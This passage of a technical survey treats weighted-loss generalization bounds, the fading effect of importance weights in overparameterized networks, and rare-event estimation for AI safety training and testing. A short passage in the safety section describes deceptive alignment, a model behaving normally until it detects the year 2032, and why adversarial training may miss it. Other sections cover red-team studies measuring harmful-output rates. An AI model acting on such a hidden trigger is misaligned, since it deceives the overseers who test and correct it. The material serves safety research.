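For C = 1,000, V = 10 and n = 100,000, the first expression is 0.32, so larger costs do make the problem harder. This is consistent with the upper bounds. A classifier that always raises an alarm has a loss of at most 1 per case, so the best risk is never above 1. For a risk of about 1, the self-bounding argument gives an error of order √(CV/n), up to logarithmic factors. With the largest margin, the lower bound is (1 + C)V/n, which rises with C and falls as 1/n, like the bound for a hypothesis with zero observed risk.

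An upper bound that uses only the range of the costs can be far from this limit. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues (2017), in *Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification*, study K classes with costs between 0 and 1. Their method predicts the cost of each label and picks the label with the lowest prediction. If the class of cost predictors contains the true expected costs and has pseudo-dimension d, the excess cost is of the order of √(Kd/n), up to logarithms. It falls to the order of Kd/n when the best label's cost is always lower than the others' by a fixed amount. For costs of up to 1,000, the first result must be multiplied by 1,000, which gives about 14 with two classes, d = 10 and n = 100,000.

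### Margin bounds from December 2025

Many classifiers give each class a score and predict the class with the highest one. The margin on an example is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. When the margin is wide, a small change in the scores would not alter the prediction. Margin bounds give stronger guarantees when margins are wide.

Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions*, extend such bounds to costs. Their margin loss equals the full cost of the example for a wrong prediction, falls linearly as the margin grows and reaches zero at a margin of ρ. (The printed definition compares the true class with itself as well, which would make the loss equal the full cost everywhere. A later derivation in the paper leaves that comparison out.) For K classes and a largest cost of C, the theorem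 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

R_C(h) ≤ average margin loss + 4C√(2K) · ℜ + √( log(1/δ)/(2n) ),

where ℜ is the Rademacher complexity of the scores.

C does not appear in the last term, which would be remarkable if it held for large costs. But the proof treats the margin loss as a number between 0 and 1, and this requires costs of at most 1. The proof also produces a factor of 1/ρ in the complexity term, which the statement omits. With both corrections, the bound for larger costs is

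R_C(h) ≤ average margin loss + (4C√(2K)/ρ) · ℜ + C√( log(1/δ)/(2n) ).

The paper applies the theorem to the balanced loss, which weights a mistake on each class by one divided by the class's probability. With one positive in 10,000, a miss has weight 10,000 and a false alarm has weight almost exactly 1, as in the earlier example. The printed bound fails too often for a hypothesis class whose only member confidently labels everything negative. That hypothesis has a true balanced risk of 1, and the class has complexity 0. With 100,000 examples, the average margin loss is a tenth of the number of positives in the sample, and the printed confidence term is 0.004. The bound is therefore false whenever the sample contains fewer than ten positives, which happens 46% of the time rather than the stated maximum of 5%.

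The corrected confidence term is 39, although the balanced risk for two classes cannot exceed 2. For linear, kernel or neural network models with limits on weight size, Cortes and colleagues bound ℜ by √(K/n) times a constant that depends on those limits and on input size. Even if that constant is no larger than ρ, the complexity term is about 360, which is also far above 2. Like Hoeffding's inequality, this bound depends on the largest cost and does not account for how rarely a mistake incurs it.

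Minimizing a smooth substitute for the balanced loss introduces a further gap. For cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class) weighted by inverse class frequency, Cortes and colleagues prove that an excess of t above the minimum limits the excess balanced risk to

√(2t/p_min),

where p_min is the probability of the rarest class. This form holds if the scores are either unrestricted or bounded in a suitable way and the class can attain the lowest possible weighted cross-entropy. When p_min is 1/10,000, guaranteeing a balanced risk within 0.1 of the best requires a weighted cross-entropy within 0.0000005 of its minimum.

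## What weights do in large neural networks

The bounds so far limit how far a weighted empirical risk can be from the true risk. They hold for whichever hypothesis the learner picks, so they don't show whether the weights affected that choice. A simple model such as a straight line has to make errors somewhere, and importance or cost weights determine where. But a large neural network can often fit every training example. Its weighted empirical error is then zero for any weights, and training may produce much the same classifier with or without them.

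Most of the earlier bounds are also uninformative for such a network. If a class can fit any labeling of the n training inputs, its VC dimension is at least n, so the error terms in the bounds for infinite classes exceed 1.

### Why a perfect fit can cancel the weights

The weighted training loss is a sum of terms w_i ℓ_i, where no loss ℓ_i is negative. With positive weights, the sum is zero exactly when every ℓ_i is zero. If some parameters achieve this, the minimizers are therefore the same for all positive weights. These minimizers need to agree only on the training examples, whereas a well-specified model needs no weights because its best parameters are right for every input.

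The training algorithm determines which minimizer the learner finds. For a linear model with squared error, gradient descent from zero only adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters. Exactly one perfect fit is a linear combination of the training inputs, so gradient descent reaches it for any positive weights.

Classifiers usually minimize the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. For two classes labeled +1 and −1, the margin is the score times the label. The loss approaches zero only as the parameters grow without limit, but a linear classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of its parameters. In 2018, Daniel Soudry and co-authors proved that on linearly separable data this direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose smallest margin is as large as possible for parameters of a fixed length.

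*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) briefly explains why whole-number weights do not change this limit. A weight of 3 has the same effect as three copies of the example, and copies do not move the maximum-margin boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves the same result for any weights between 1/M and M.

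### Two points on a line

Suppose that the training data are a positive example at x = 1 with weight 100 and a negative example at x = −1 with weight 1. The classifier's score is ax + b, so its boundary is at x = −b/a. The two margins are m₁ = a + b and m₂ = a − b. For large margins the logistic loss is close to e^(−m), so take the training loss to be

100e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂).

Gradient descent with very small steps from a = b = 0 then gives

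m₁ = log(1 + 200t) and m₂ = log(1 + 2t),

where t is the step size times the number of steps. The boundary is at −(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂).

| Training time t | m₁ | m₂ | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.30 | 1.10 | −0.66 |
| 100 | 9.90 | 5.30 | −0.30 |
| 10,000 | 14.51 | 9.90 | −0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.11 | 14.51 | −0.14 |

At first the weight pushes the boundary far towards the negative example. The difference between the margins then levels off at log 100, or about 4.6, while their sum keeps growing. The boundary therefore drifts back towards 0, where it would have been without weights, but so slowly that it doesn't reach −0.01 until t is about 5 × 10^98. More generally, w e^(−m) equals e^(−(m − log w)), so a weight w has the same effect as subtracting log w from the margin, and this fixed shift matters less as margins grow.

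L2 regularization, which adds a penalty λ(a² + b²) to the loss, stops the parameters from growing forever. The boundary then settles at −0.50 for λ = 0.1, −0.28 for λ = 0.001 and −0.16 for λ = 0.000001. The weight has a lasting effect, and the size of that effect depends on λ.

### The fading effect in experiments

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found a similar pattern in neural networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using 5,000 images of each. They weighted the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images the network labeled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), most weights had no distinguishable effect.

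The networks also tended to agree on individual images. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 weightings led to the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison is not quite fair, because each weighting's label was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes some of the randomness. Flipping 5% of the training labels, so that no classifier could be perfect on new data, made little difference, and the network could still fit the wrong labels.

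L2 regularization with a coefficient of 0.001 restored part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off hidden units at random during training, did not, and Byrd and Lipton point out that it does not penalize large parameters. In a deeper network, the weights still had an effect after 1,000 epochs with batch normalization, which rescales the values passed between layers, but not without it. Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain this, since the final layer's parameters still grew large. They also object to relying on L2 regularization, because the strength of the penalty then determines how much the weights count, and there is no clear rule for choosing that strength. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect faded and that L2 regularization restored some of it.

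When Byrd and Lipton trained a network on fewer images of one class, it predicted that class less often, a lasting effect that weighting the loss did not correct. Removing examples can change which points lie closest to the decision boundary, and those points determine the maximum margin. Rejection sampling, which removes examples, can therefore work in a network that fits all its training data, even though weighting for the same target distribution does not.

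### Margins and the second moment

Xu and colleagues bound how quickly the effect fades for linear classifiers on separable data. Their bound on the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks as 1/log t, the same rate as in the two-point example. The weights change only the constant, so they can speed up training, especially if the points nearest the boundary have the largest weights. If the data are not separable, the weights permanently affect the part of the solution that depends on the inseparable examples.

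One theorem for neural networks concerns the minimizer of the weighted loss plus a small penalty on the parameters. For any bounded weights, as the penalty goes to zero, the smallest margin, measured after rescaling the parameters to length 1, approaches its largest possible value. The theorem requires a network that can separate the data and whose score is multiplied by a fixed power of c when all its parameters are multiplied by a positive number c, which rules out the usual bias terms. The weights may still affect predictions, because two networks can have the same smallest margin and disagree on new inputs.

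Their generalization bound uses the same rescaled margins. For a network with H layers and inputs of length at most C, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on the target is at most the sum of these terms:

- the sum of w(x_i) over the training examples with a margin below γ, divided by n
- C√d_2 / (γ H^((H−1)/2) √n)
- √( log log₂(4C/γ)/n ) + √( log(1/δ)/n ).

In the first term, w is the true importance weight, regardless of the weights the learner used in training. If every training example has a margin of at least γ, the first term is zero, but the second still contains √d_2, so a mismatch between source and target weakens the guarantee even when the training weights do not affect the network. Training weights affect the bound only through the margins. Before training converges, a larger training weight tends to increase an example's margin, which helps most when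 the example's importance weight is large.

The last term as printed is too small when δ is small. Suppose x is always 1 or −1, the label is always positive, and the classifier is linear without an intercept. If x = −1 makes up half of the target but 0.01% of the source, d_2 is about 2,500. A source sample of 100,000 has a 0.0045% chance of containing no x = −1, and the trained classifier is then wrong on half of the target. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.000001, the printed bound is only 0.17, so it fails at least 45 times as often as δ allows. The confidence term √(2d_2 log(1/δ)/n) from the bound of Eshima and colleagues is 0.83 here, which exceeds the target error of 0.5 on these samples.

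### Losses that fall more slowly

Wang and colleagues argue that the exponential tail of the logistic loss is what makes the weights fade. They propose a loss that falls as a power of the margin, such as 1/m, once the margin is large. In the two-point example, m₁ and m₂ then grow as the cube roots of 100t and t. Their ratio stays at the cube root of 100, or about 4.6, so the boundary stays near −0.65 however long training lasts. For any linearly separable data and a loss that falls as 1/m^k, they prove that the direction of the parameters converges to the one that minimizes

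Σ w_i / m_i^k

among parameters of a fixed length, which depends on the weights.

They also compare the two kinds of loss on new data. In their setting, the inputs have many dimensions, each class forms a cluster, and one class has τ times as many training examples as the other, while the test data are balanced. If the clusters are far enough apart, the test error with the loss 1/m and a weight of about τ³ on the rarer class goes to zero as the sample size and the number of dimensions grow. When the imbalance is severe, the maximum-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8.

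For τ = 10, this weight is 1,000, whereas the importance weight is 10. The larger weight compensates for the cube root, but the weighted training loss no longer estimates the loss on the target.

The theory covers only linear classifiers, so Wang and colleagues also tested neural networks. One task was to tell cats from dogs, with ten cats for every dog. The other was to recognize hair color in celebrity photographs, where each of the four groups had between 33 and 1,446 training images. Among networks trained past a perfect fit, the weighted version of the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy, which has an exponential tail, by up to 9% in test accuracy. Stopping training early improved accuracy with both losses. Discarding images from the larger groups was also a strong alternative.

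### The order in which a network learns

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain why weighting helps before its effect fades. They trained a three-layer convolutional network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 and common digits from rare ones by step 150, but it began to tell the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it had learned common and rare digits about equally well by step 70.

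Their theory models the network as a product of two matrices and uses squared error instead of cross-entropy. Under these simplifications, the time needed to learn to distinguish two equally common classes is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples in each. With 10 examples per class instead of 100, learning should take √10 ≈ 3.2 times as long. In the experiment, it took about 4.6 times as long.

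Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size almost remove the delay. At an imbalance ratio of 10, learning the last distinction without weights takes 3.2 times as long as learning the first. With weights it takes 1.13 times as long, and this factor stays below √2 for any imbalance. The weights in the experiment were stronger than those in the theorem, and by the same formula they would make the network learn to separate the rare digits first. In the model, training reaches the same solution with or without weights.

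When a learner stops early, the stopping time partly determines how much the weights count, as in the two-point example.

### Retraining only the last layer

A learner can also retrain only the last layer of a trained network, which is a linear model on the features that the earlier layers compute. If there are fewer features than retraining examples, this model often cannot fit every example, so the loss weights keep their effect.

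Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derive the best weight for the rarer of two classes. They assume squared error and Gaussian features, and aim for the lowest error on whichever class does worse. Let p be the rarer class's share of the examples and r the number of features divided by the number of examples. The weight that makes the two error rates equal is

(1 − p)/p + ( (1 − p)/p − 1 ) · r/(2p − r).

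The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes, and the second corrects for limited data. For p = 0.2, the best weight is 4 with unlimited data, 7 at r = 0.2 and 13 at r = 0.3. The formula fails at r = 0.4 because there are then twice as many features as examples of the rarer class. For r of 0.4 or more, no finite weight makes the error rates equal.

Weighting gives a lower error here than discarding examples, whereas Byrd and Lipton found the opposite for whole networks. With p = 0.2, r = 0.2 and each class's mean two standard deviations from the midpoint between the means, the formulas give an error of 5.5% with the best weight and 9.1% when examples of the common class are discarded until the classes are the same size.

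Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula on photographs. Most features carried little information, so they counted only the main directions of variation, which numbered three for celebrity faces. In that task 21% of people had straight hair, so with 20 retraining images the formula gives a weight of 5.3 instead of 3.8. The larger weight greatly reduced the error on the worse class. With 1,000 images the two weights are nearly the same, and neither was the best. The formula also depends on how one counts the features, and the researchers describe their method as heuristic.

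### Evidence from language models

During pretraining, language models are usually far from a perfect fit. Many different words can follow the same text, so the average loss stays well above zero, and the argument that weights lose their effect does not apply. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, an eighth of them from mathematical text. Doubling the weight on the mathematical text raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 27.7% to 38.6%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also rose slightly, from 31.4% to 32.3%. Increasing the weight further eventually lowered the MMLU score.

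They then let the weights adapt during training and added computer code to the data. The gain on GSM8K over equal weights was 14.8 percentage points after 120 billion tokens and 17.1 after 240 billion. This increase suggests that the effect of the weights was not fading with longer training, although each result comes from a single run.

Weighting can still make training slower than sampling the same data more often. In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that the two are equivalent when each step uses all the data, but that weighting gives noisier steps when each uses a small batch. They measure this noise by the second moment of the weights, d_2. In one experiment, they trained a model to translate English into Czech, with 56 million sentence pairs, and Romanian, with 600,000. Their strongest setting raises Romanian's share from 1% to 29%, which gives a d_2 of about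 8.3. Sampling sped up learning, but in a similar experiment with French it also caused overfitting on Romanian. With enough training, weighting and sampling reached the same validation loss.

The effect of the weights is more likely to fade in fine-tuning, where a model may see a small data set several times. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize whether two sentences have the same meaning. The effect faded, but with the more extreme weights the results took over 100 epochs to settle. People normally fine-tune BERT for only three or four epochs.

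More recent models also respond to weights in short fine-tuning runs. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 525 models to follow instructions, varying the weights on prompt words and response words. The usual choice, which counts only the response, did not have the best average score in any of the 15 combinations of model and data set. This alone is weak evidence, because any one of the 35 settings would have about a 65% chance of never coming first if the weights made no difference. But some gains were large, such as one model's rise in average score from 53.2 to 64.0. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) also reports that the prompt's weight had a statistically significant effect when the data had short responses.

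These 525 runs lasted one to five epochs and used weight decay, which limits the size of the parameters much as L2 regularization does. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes weighting examples by quality to train a Polish language model, also with weight decay and for three epochs. No published experiment appears to have fine-tuned a modern large language model with different positive weights until it fit all its training data, so it is unknown how many epochs the weights would take to lose their effect, or whether they would lose it completely.

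## Giving rare catastrophic outcomes a large weight in safety training

People who train an AI system may consider one catastrophic action worse than thousands of minor mistakes. A simple way to express this is to give catastrophes a very large weight in the training loss. The bounds for weighted losses suggest that this will not get far, by the following argument:

- The safety objective is an expected loss in which a catastrophe costs C and anything else costs at most 1.
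- The training cases come from a distribution in which catastrophes have a small probability p.
- The loss therefore has a range of C and a second moment of about C²p, so a useful guarantee takes on the order of 1/p cases.

Each step relies on an assumption that can fail in practice. Some failures make the problem easier than the argument suggests, and others make it harder.

### From the cost of a crash to the number of test miles

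The relative error of the estimated catastrophe rate is about 1/√(np), where n is the number of cases and p is the true rate. Like any cost weight, C cancels from this error, so n has to be several times 1/p however large C is.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a car company that considers one crash worse than losing 10^8 miles of faultless driving. Selling the car is therefore worthwhile only if it crashes less than once in 10^8 miles. Let the benefit of one faultless mile be 1 and the loss from a crash be C = 10^8. Suppose the company wants to estimate the expected loss per mile to within 1 unit, with 95% confidence. The number of test miles it needs depends on which argument it uses.

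| Argument | Test miles |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality, with range C | 1.5 × 10^16 |
| Maurer's inequality, with second moment C²p and p = 10^−8 | 6 × 10^8 |
| A test with no crashes at all | 3 × 10^8 |

Uesato and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality in their appendix and conclude that crashes multiply the necessary number of trips by 10^16. Most of that factor comes from the inequality, which ignores how rare crashes are. The remaining factor of about 10^8 is real. Even a car that crashes exactly once per 10^8 miles has a 37% chance of completing 10^8 miles without a crash. (The appendix also puts the chance of seeing no failure in 2/p trials above 50%. Its own formula gives e^(−2), or 14%.)

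Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stay standing, using fewer than 300,000 episodes, and it then fell in about one episode in 110,000. A tester would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the training took. When they compared 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training, ordinary testing found no falls for 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. Later versions were not always more reliable. They suggest that training included too few falls to reduce them steadily.

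### Choosing the cost

The weight C determines how many ordinary mistakes are worth accepting to avoid one catastrophe. Suppose one model causes a catastrophe once in a million cases, and another never does but refuses 1% of harmless requests, with a loss of 1 for each refusal. The second model is better only if C is above 10,000. Someone who knows C only to within a factor of 100 may be unable to tell which model is better.

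If C is infinite, the expected loss is infinite for every model that can fail. A model that fails once in ten cases then has the same expected loss as one that fails once in 10^12.

Setting a limit on the failure rate avoids having to choose C. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, use two separate criteria: how well the system does its ordinary task, and a type of failure that should not happen even once after deployment. The loss for the second criterion is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so its range is no longer a problem. But the limit has to be very low. For a 99% chance of no catastrophe in N uses, the failure rate can be at most about 0.01/N. With a billion uses this is 10^−11, and establishing it would take a test of 3 × 10^11 cases with no failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers even larger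 deployments, in which more than a billion people run agents continuously.

The essay *low stakes alignment* describes the favourable case, in which no single decision can do much harm. C is then small, and developers can train on the average loss with ordinary sample sizes. If the system starts behaving badly, they can collect new data and correct the system before the harm adds up. This works only if AI systems cannot quickly seize resources or corrupt the training process.

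### Wrong labels get the large weight too

Suppose that one case in 10,000 is a real catastrophe and that labelers wrongly mark one ordinary case in 1,000 as catastrophic. A million cases then include 100 real catastrophes and about 1,000 false ones. Each gets the weight C, so the false catastrophes get about ten times as much total weight as the real ones.

With C = 10,000, raising an alarm is the best decision whenever the probability of a catastrophe exceeds about 0.01%. If the labeling errors fall evenly on ordinary cases, every ordinary input appears to have a 0.1% chance of being catastrophic, so a learner that minimizes the weighted loss will raise an alarm on every case. The same happens for any C above 999, so the accuracy of the labels limits how large a useful weight can be. A large network that fits each label separately could instead learn to raise false alarms near the mislabeled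 cases.

Missed catastrophes do much less damage in training than false alarms. If labelers miss one real catastrophe in 1,000, a training set that should contain 100 loses 0.1 of a case on average.

Having a second labeler check the flagged cases is an easy remedy, because only about 1,100 in a million are flagged. If the second labeler makes errors at the same rate as the first and independently, about one false catastrophe remains alongside the 100 real ones. However, both labelers can make the same mistake on ambiguous cases. Ziegler and colleagues collected two labels for each case in their ordinary test set and a third when the first two disagreed. For training, they deliberately accepted more false alarms and treated every case marked "Unsure" as a failure.

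### Shared structure and missing kinds of failure

A general bound has to hold even if ordinary cases contain no information about dangerous ones, but in practice they often contain some. A driving system that learns to slow down for bends may also slow down for a sharper bend than any in its training data, just as a correctly specified regression model can extrapolate beyond its training inputs.

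Training a system on related failures can also make it more reliable. Uesato and colleagues trained their driving agent on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test, and its failure rate fell roughly 20-fold. Ziegler and colleagues found that training a classifier on two kinds of misleading example made it harder to fool with a third. However, Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that protection against failures found by one search method generally carries over poorly to failures found by another.

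Failures that have little in common are much harder to prevent. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated kinds of dangerous case, each with probability 0.00001. Together they make up 1% of cases, so a sample of 10,000 contains about 100 of them, which on average cover only about 95 of the 1,000 kinds. A model that handles only the kinds it has seen makes no mistakes in training but still fails in about 0.9% of new cases. Raising C changes nothing, because the weight multiplies a loss that is already zero for every case in the sample.

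The probability p can also change after training. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, warns that rare failures can become much more likely when the distribution of inputs shifts, for instance because people try to provoke a failure. Hilton's extreme example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

This is a form of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only as long as it appears to be in training. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes it as a particularly dangerous case in which adversarial training might fail. Adversarial training searches for inputs on which a model fails and adds them to its training data. The search will miss this failure if it never produces an input with a convincing sign that the year is 2032.

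### Sampling failures more often and weighting them down

Developers can draw training or test cases from a proposal distribution in which dangerous cases are more common than in the target distribution, then reduce the weight on those cases to compensate. If dangerous cases have probability p in the target and q in the proposal, their importance weight is p/q, and their full weight is Cp/q instead of the cost weight C alone.

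For example, let p be 0.0001 and C be 10,000, and let dangerous cases make up half of the proposal. Each dangerous case then has an importance weight of 0.0002, which multiplied by C gives a full weight of 2. Ordinary cases also have a weight of about 2, so the weighted loss never exceeds 2, compared with 10,000 under natural sampling.

The estimates also become much more precise. If a model fails on a tenth of dangerous cases, 10,000 natural cases contain 0.1 failures on average, and the estimated failure rate has a relative error of 316%. With the proposal, there are about 500 failures and the relative error falls to 4.4%. In training, the proposal also gives a large network new examples to learn from, whereas the effect of a large weight on a single example can fade.

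Developers need to know p and q to calculate the weights. They also need to produce dangerous cases in realistic proportions. If people invent the cases by hand, nobody knows how likely each one is in deployment. The cases can still be used for training, but they don't give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate.

In the proposal sample, five of the 5,000 ordinary cases are falsely labeled as catastrophes. Each of these has an importance weight of 2, compared with 0.0002 for a real dangerous case. If the learner multiplies both weights by C, the five errors have a total weight of 10C and the 5,000 real dangerous cases have a total of C, so the ratio is still ten to one. The learner can avoid this by basing the cost on how each case was produced instead of on its label.

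### How many cases a rare event takes

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a theorem for rare events that is about relative error. Let A be the event that the system fails, with probability p under the target P. Let P_A be the distribution of cases in which it fails, so that P_A(x) = P(x)/p for those cases. The theorem states that the necessary sample size is roughly

exp(D(P_A‖Q)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and Q is the distribution of the sample. As with their theorem for ordinary averages, this holds if the logarithm of P_A/Q does not vary too much among failures.

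If the sample comes from the target itself, P_A/Q equals 1/p for every failure, so the sample size is about 1/p. The ideal proposal is P_A, for which the ratio is 1 and the formula gives a sample size of one. Every draw is then a failure with an importance weight of exactly p, so one draw is enough to determine p. But building this proposal requires already knowing which cases fail.

For other proposals, let q be the probability of failure under Q and let Q_A be the distribution of those failures. Since Q equals q · Q_A on A, the formula splits into two factors:

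exp(D(P_A‖Q)) = (1/q) · exp(D(P_A‖Q_A)).

The first factor is small if the proposal distribution often produces failures, and the second is small if it produces the different kinds of failure in about the right proportions.

Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the theorem by estimating the probability of at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, using either fair tosses or tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The sample sizes they print, about 10^45 and 10^28, are wrong. The exact probability is 1.5 × 10^−17, so the correct size for fair tosses is 1/p, or about 6.5 × 10^16. For the biased coin, it is exp(D), or about 5. In practice, 1,000 draws of 100 biased tosses each give an estimate with a relative error of about 7%.

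Proposals for real systems can miss some kinds of failure. Suppose a system has two equally likely kinds of failure. Half of all draws from the proposal are failures, but only one in 1,000 of those failures is of the second kind. The formula gives a sample size of about 32. A sample that small will almost certainly contain no failures of the second kind, and the estimated failure rate will then be about half the true rate. Seeing one takes about 2,000 draws on average. The theorem's condition does not hold because the weights of the two kinds differ by a factor of about 1,000.

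A test with no failures is also harder to interpret when its cases are drawn from a proposal. The earlier bound for a hypothesis with no observed errors becomes M_A log(1/δ)/n, where M_A is the largest importance weight that a failing case can have. In the example with equal numbers of dangerous and ordinary cases, M_A is 0.0002 if only the dangerous cases can fail. With 10,000 draws and δ = 0.05, the bound is then 6 × 10^−8. But if supposedly ordinary cases can also fail, M_A is 2 and the bound is 0.0006, twice the bound from 10,000 natural cases. The proposal therefore gives a better guarantee only if the tester already knows where failures can occur.

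### Finding a failure and measuring its rate

Uesato and colleagues built their proposal distributions by learning to predict which starting conditions were dangerous. The final agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the predictor learned mostly from earlier versions of the same agents. This approach relies on the earlier versions failing more often but in related ways.

To find a failure, they drew 1,000 random tracks for the driving agent, or 10,000 starting poses for the humanoid, and tested the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk. They repeated this until the agent failed.

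Measuring the failure rate requires a different proposal Q. Let f(x) be the probability of failure from starting condition x. The second moment of the weighted outcome is Σ P(x)² f(x)/Q(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at least (Σ P(x)√f(x))², with equality when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x). The best proposal therefore gives extra weight to dangerous starting conditions, but less than the best proposal for finding a single failure does.

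Even this proposal leaves some randomness. Suppose 1% of tracks have a 1% chance of a crash and the rest have none, so the crash rate is 0.0001. The best proposal samples only the dangerous tracks, but just 1% of its runs crash. It needs about 100 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling, instead of 10,000 times fewer.

The table shows the number of episodes for each task. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. The figures for measuring the rate are for an estimate that has a 95% probability of being within a factor of 3 of the true rate.

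| Task | Find a failure, ordinary | Find a failure, predictor | Measure the rate, ordinary | Measure the rate, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

With the predictor, finding a failure took 198 times fewer episodes in driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Estimating the failure rate took only 14 and 34 times fewer, respectively. A search can succeed by finding just one kind of failure, but an estimate has to cover every kind that contributes much to the rate.

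If the predictor overlooks a kind of failure, the estimate will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary tests in parallel and using their result if they find several failures. At worst, this takes twice as many tests as ordinary testing alone. Mixing the two distributions gives a similar safeguard, because no importance weight can exceed 2 if half of all cases come from the target distribution.

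### An early attempt at adversarial training

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues tested adversarial training on a deliberately simple task. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to block any sentence in which a character was injured. A "catastrophe" was an injury that the classifier let through.

They first trained the classifier on ordinary story excerpts, selected so that about 10% contained injuries, compared with 2.4% in a random sample. Contractors then wrote injurious sentences that fooled the classifier, and the researchers added these to the training data. Next they added automatic paraphrases of those sentences. They then added more examples, which contractors wrote using a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

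After this training, the average time that contractors needed to fool the classifier rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Some failures remained, but they seemed milder on average to a researcher who rated them without knowing which classifier each had fooled. However, that researcher rated only ten examples per classifier, and when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more serious failures than the contractors had.

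Ordinary testing could not detect the improvement. In a random sample of about 100,000 excerpts, 2,447 contained injuries, and each of the four classifiers missed two or three of them. Two misses are consistent with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%.

The experiment also used two forms of cost weighting. During training, the researchers repeated injurious examples up to five times. This seemed to help in a preliminary experiment, but the effect was not statistically significant. After training, they set a very cautious threshold of 0.18%, and the final classifier blocked every sentence that scored above it. If the scores were accurate probabilities, this threshold would be right for someone who considers a missed injury about 550 times as bad as a false alarm.

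The final classifier blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences, yet people liked the filtered continuations almost as much as the unfiltered ones. Quality dropped little because the language model could generate another sentence when one was blocked. A cautious threshold would reduce quality more in a task with only one good answer.

### Rare outputs of language models

The same sampling methods now apply to text from language models. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same request safely thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues tested this with 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each request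 10,000 times with random choices.

Angell and colleagues estimated such probabilities by drawing answers from a version of the model that they had made more prone to failure. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 0.0001.

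The evidence is weaker for the rarest outputs. The comparison used 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which contain only one harmful answer on average if the probability is 0.0001. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answer. This exclusion removes many of the rarest cases and makes the reference estimates too high on average for the rare cases that remain.

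Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful, and such judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a true probability of 0.0001 is measured as about 0.0011. Importance sampling does not correct this error, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a catastrophe so strictly that a model could not meet the definition by accident.

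Small changes in a request's wording can also change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each request. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 10^−7 for the original wording to about 10^−3 for the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such differences, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the worst rewordings produced harmful answers sooner. A low rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of a low rate in deployment.

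Estimates from 30% of the rewordings predicted the worst risk among the other 70% fairly accurately. However, the split was random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups. Requests on new subjects would be a harder test.

### Estimators that cover more kinds of failure

An altered model can produce many failures and still miss some kinds. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* therefore aims for a proposal that makes every kind of failure more likely by a similar factor. Such a proposal keeps exp(D(P_A‖Q_A)) in the two-factor formula close to 1.

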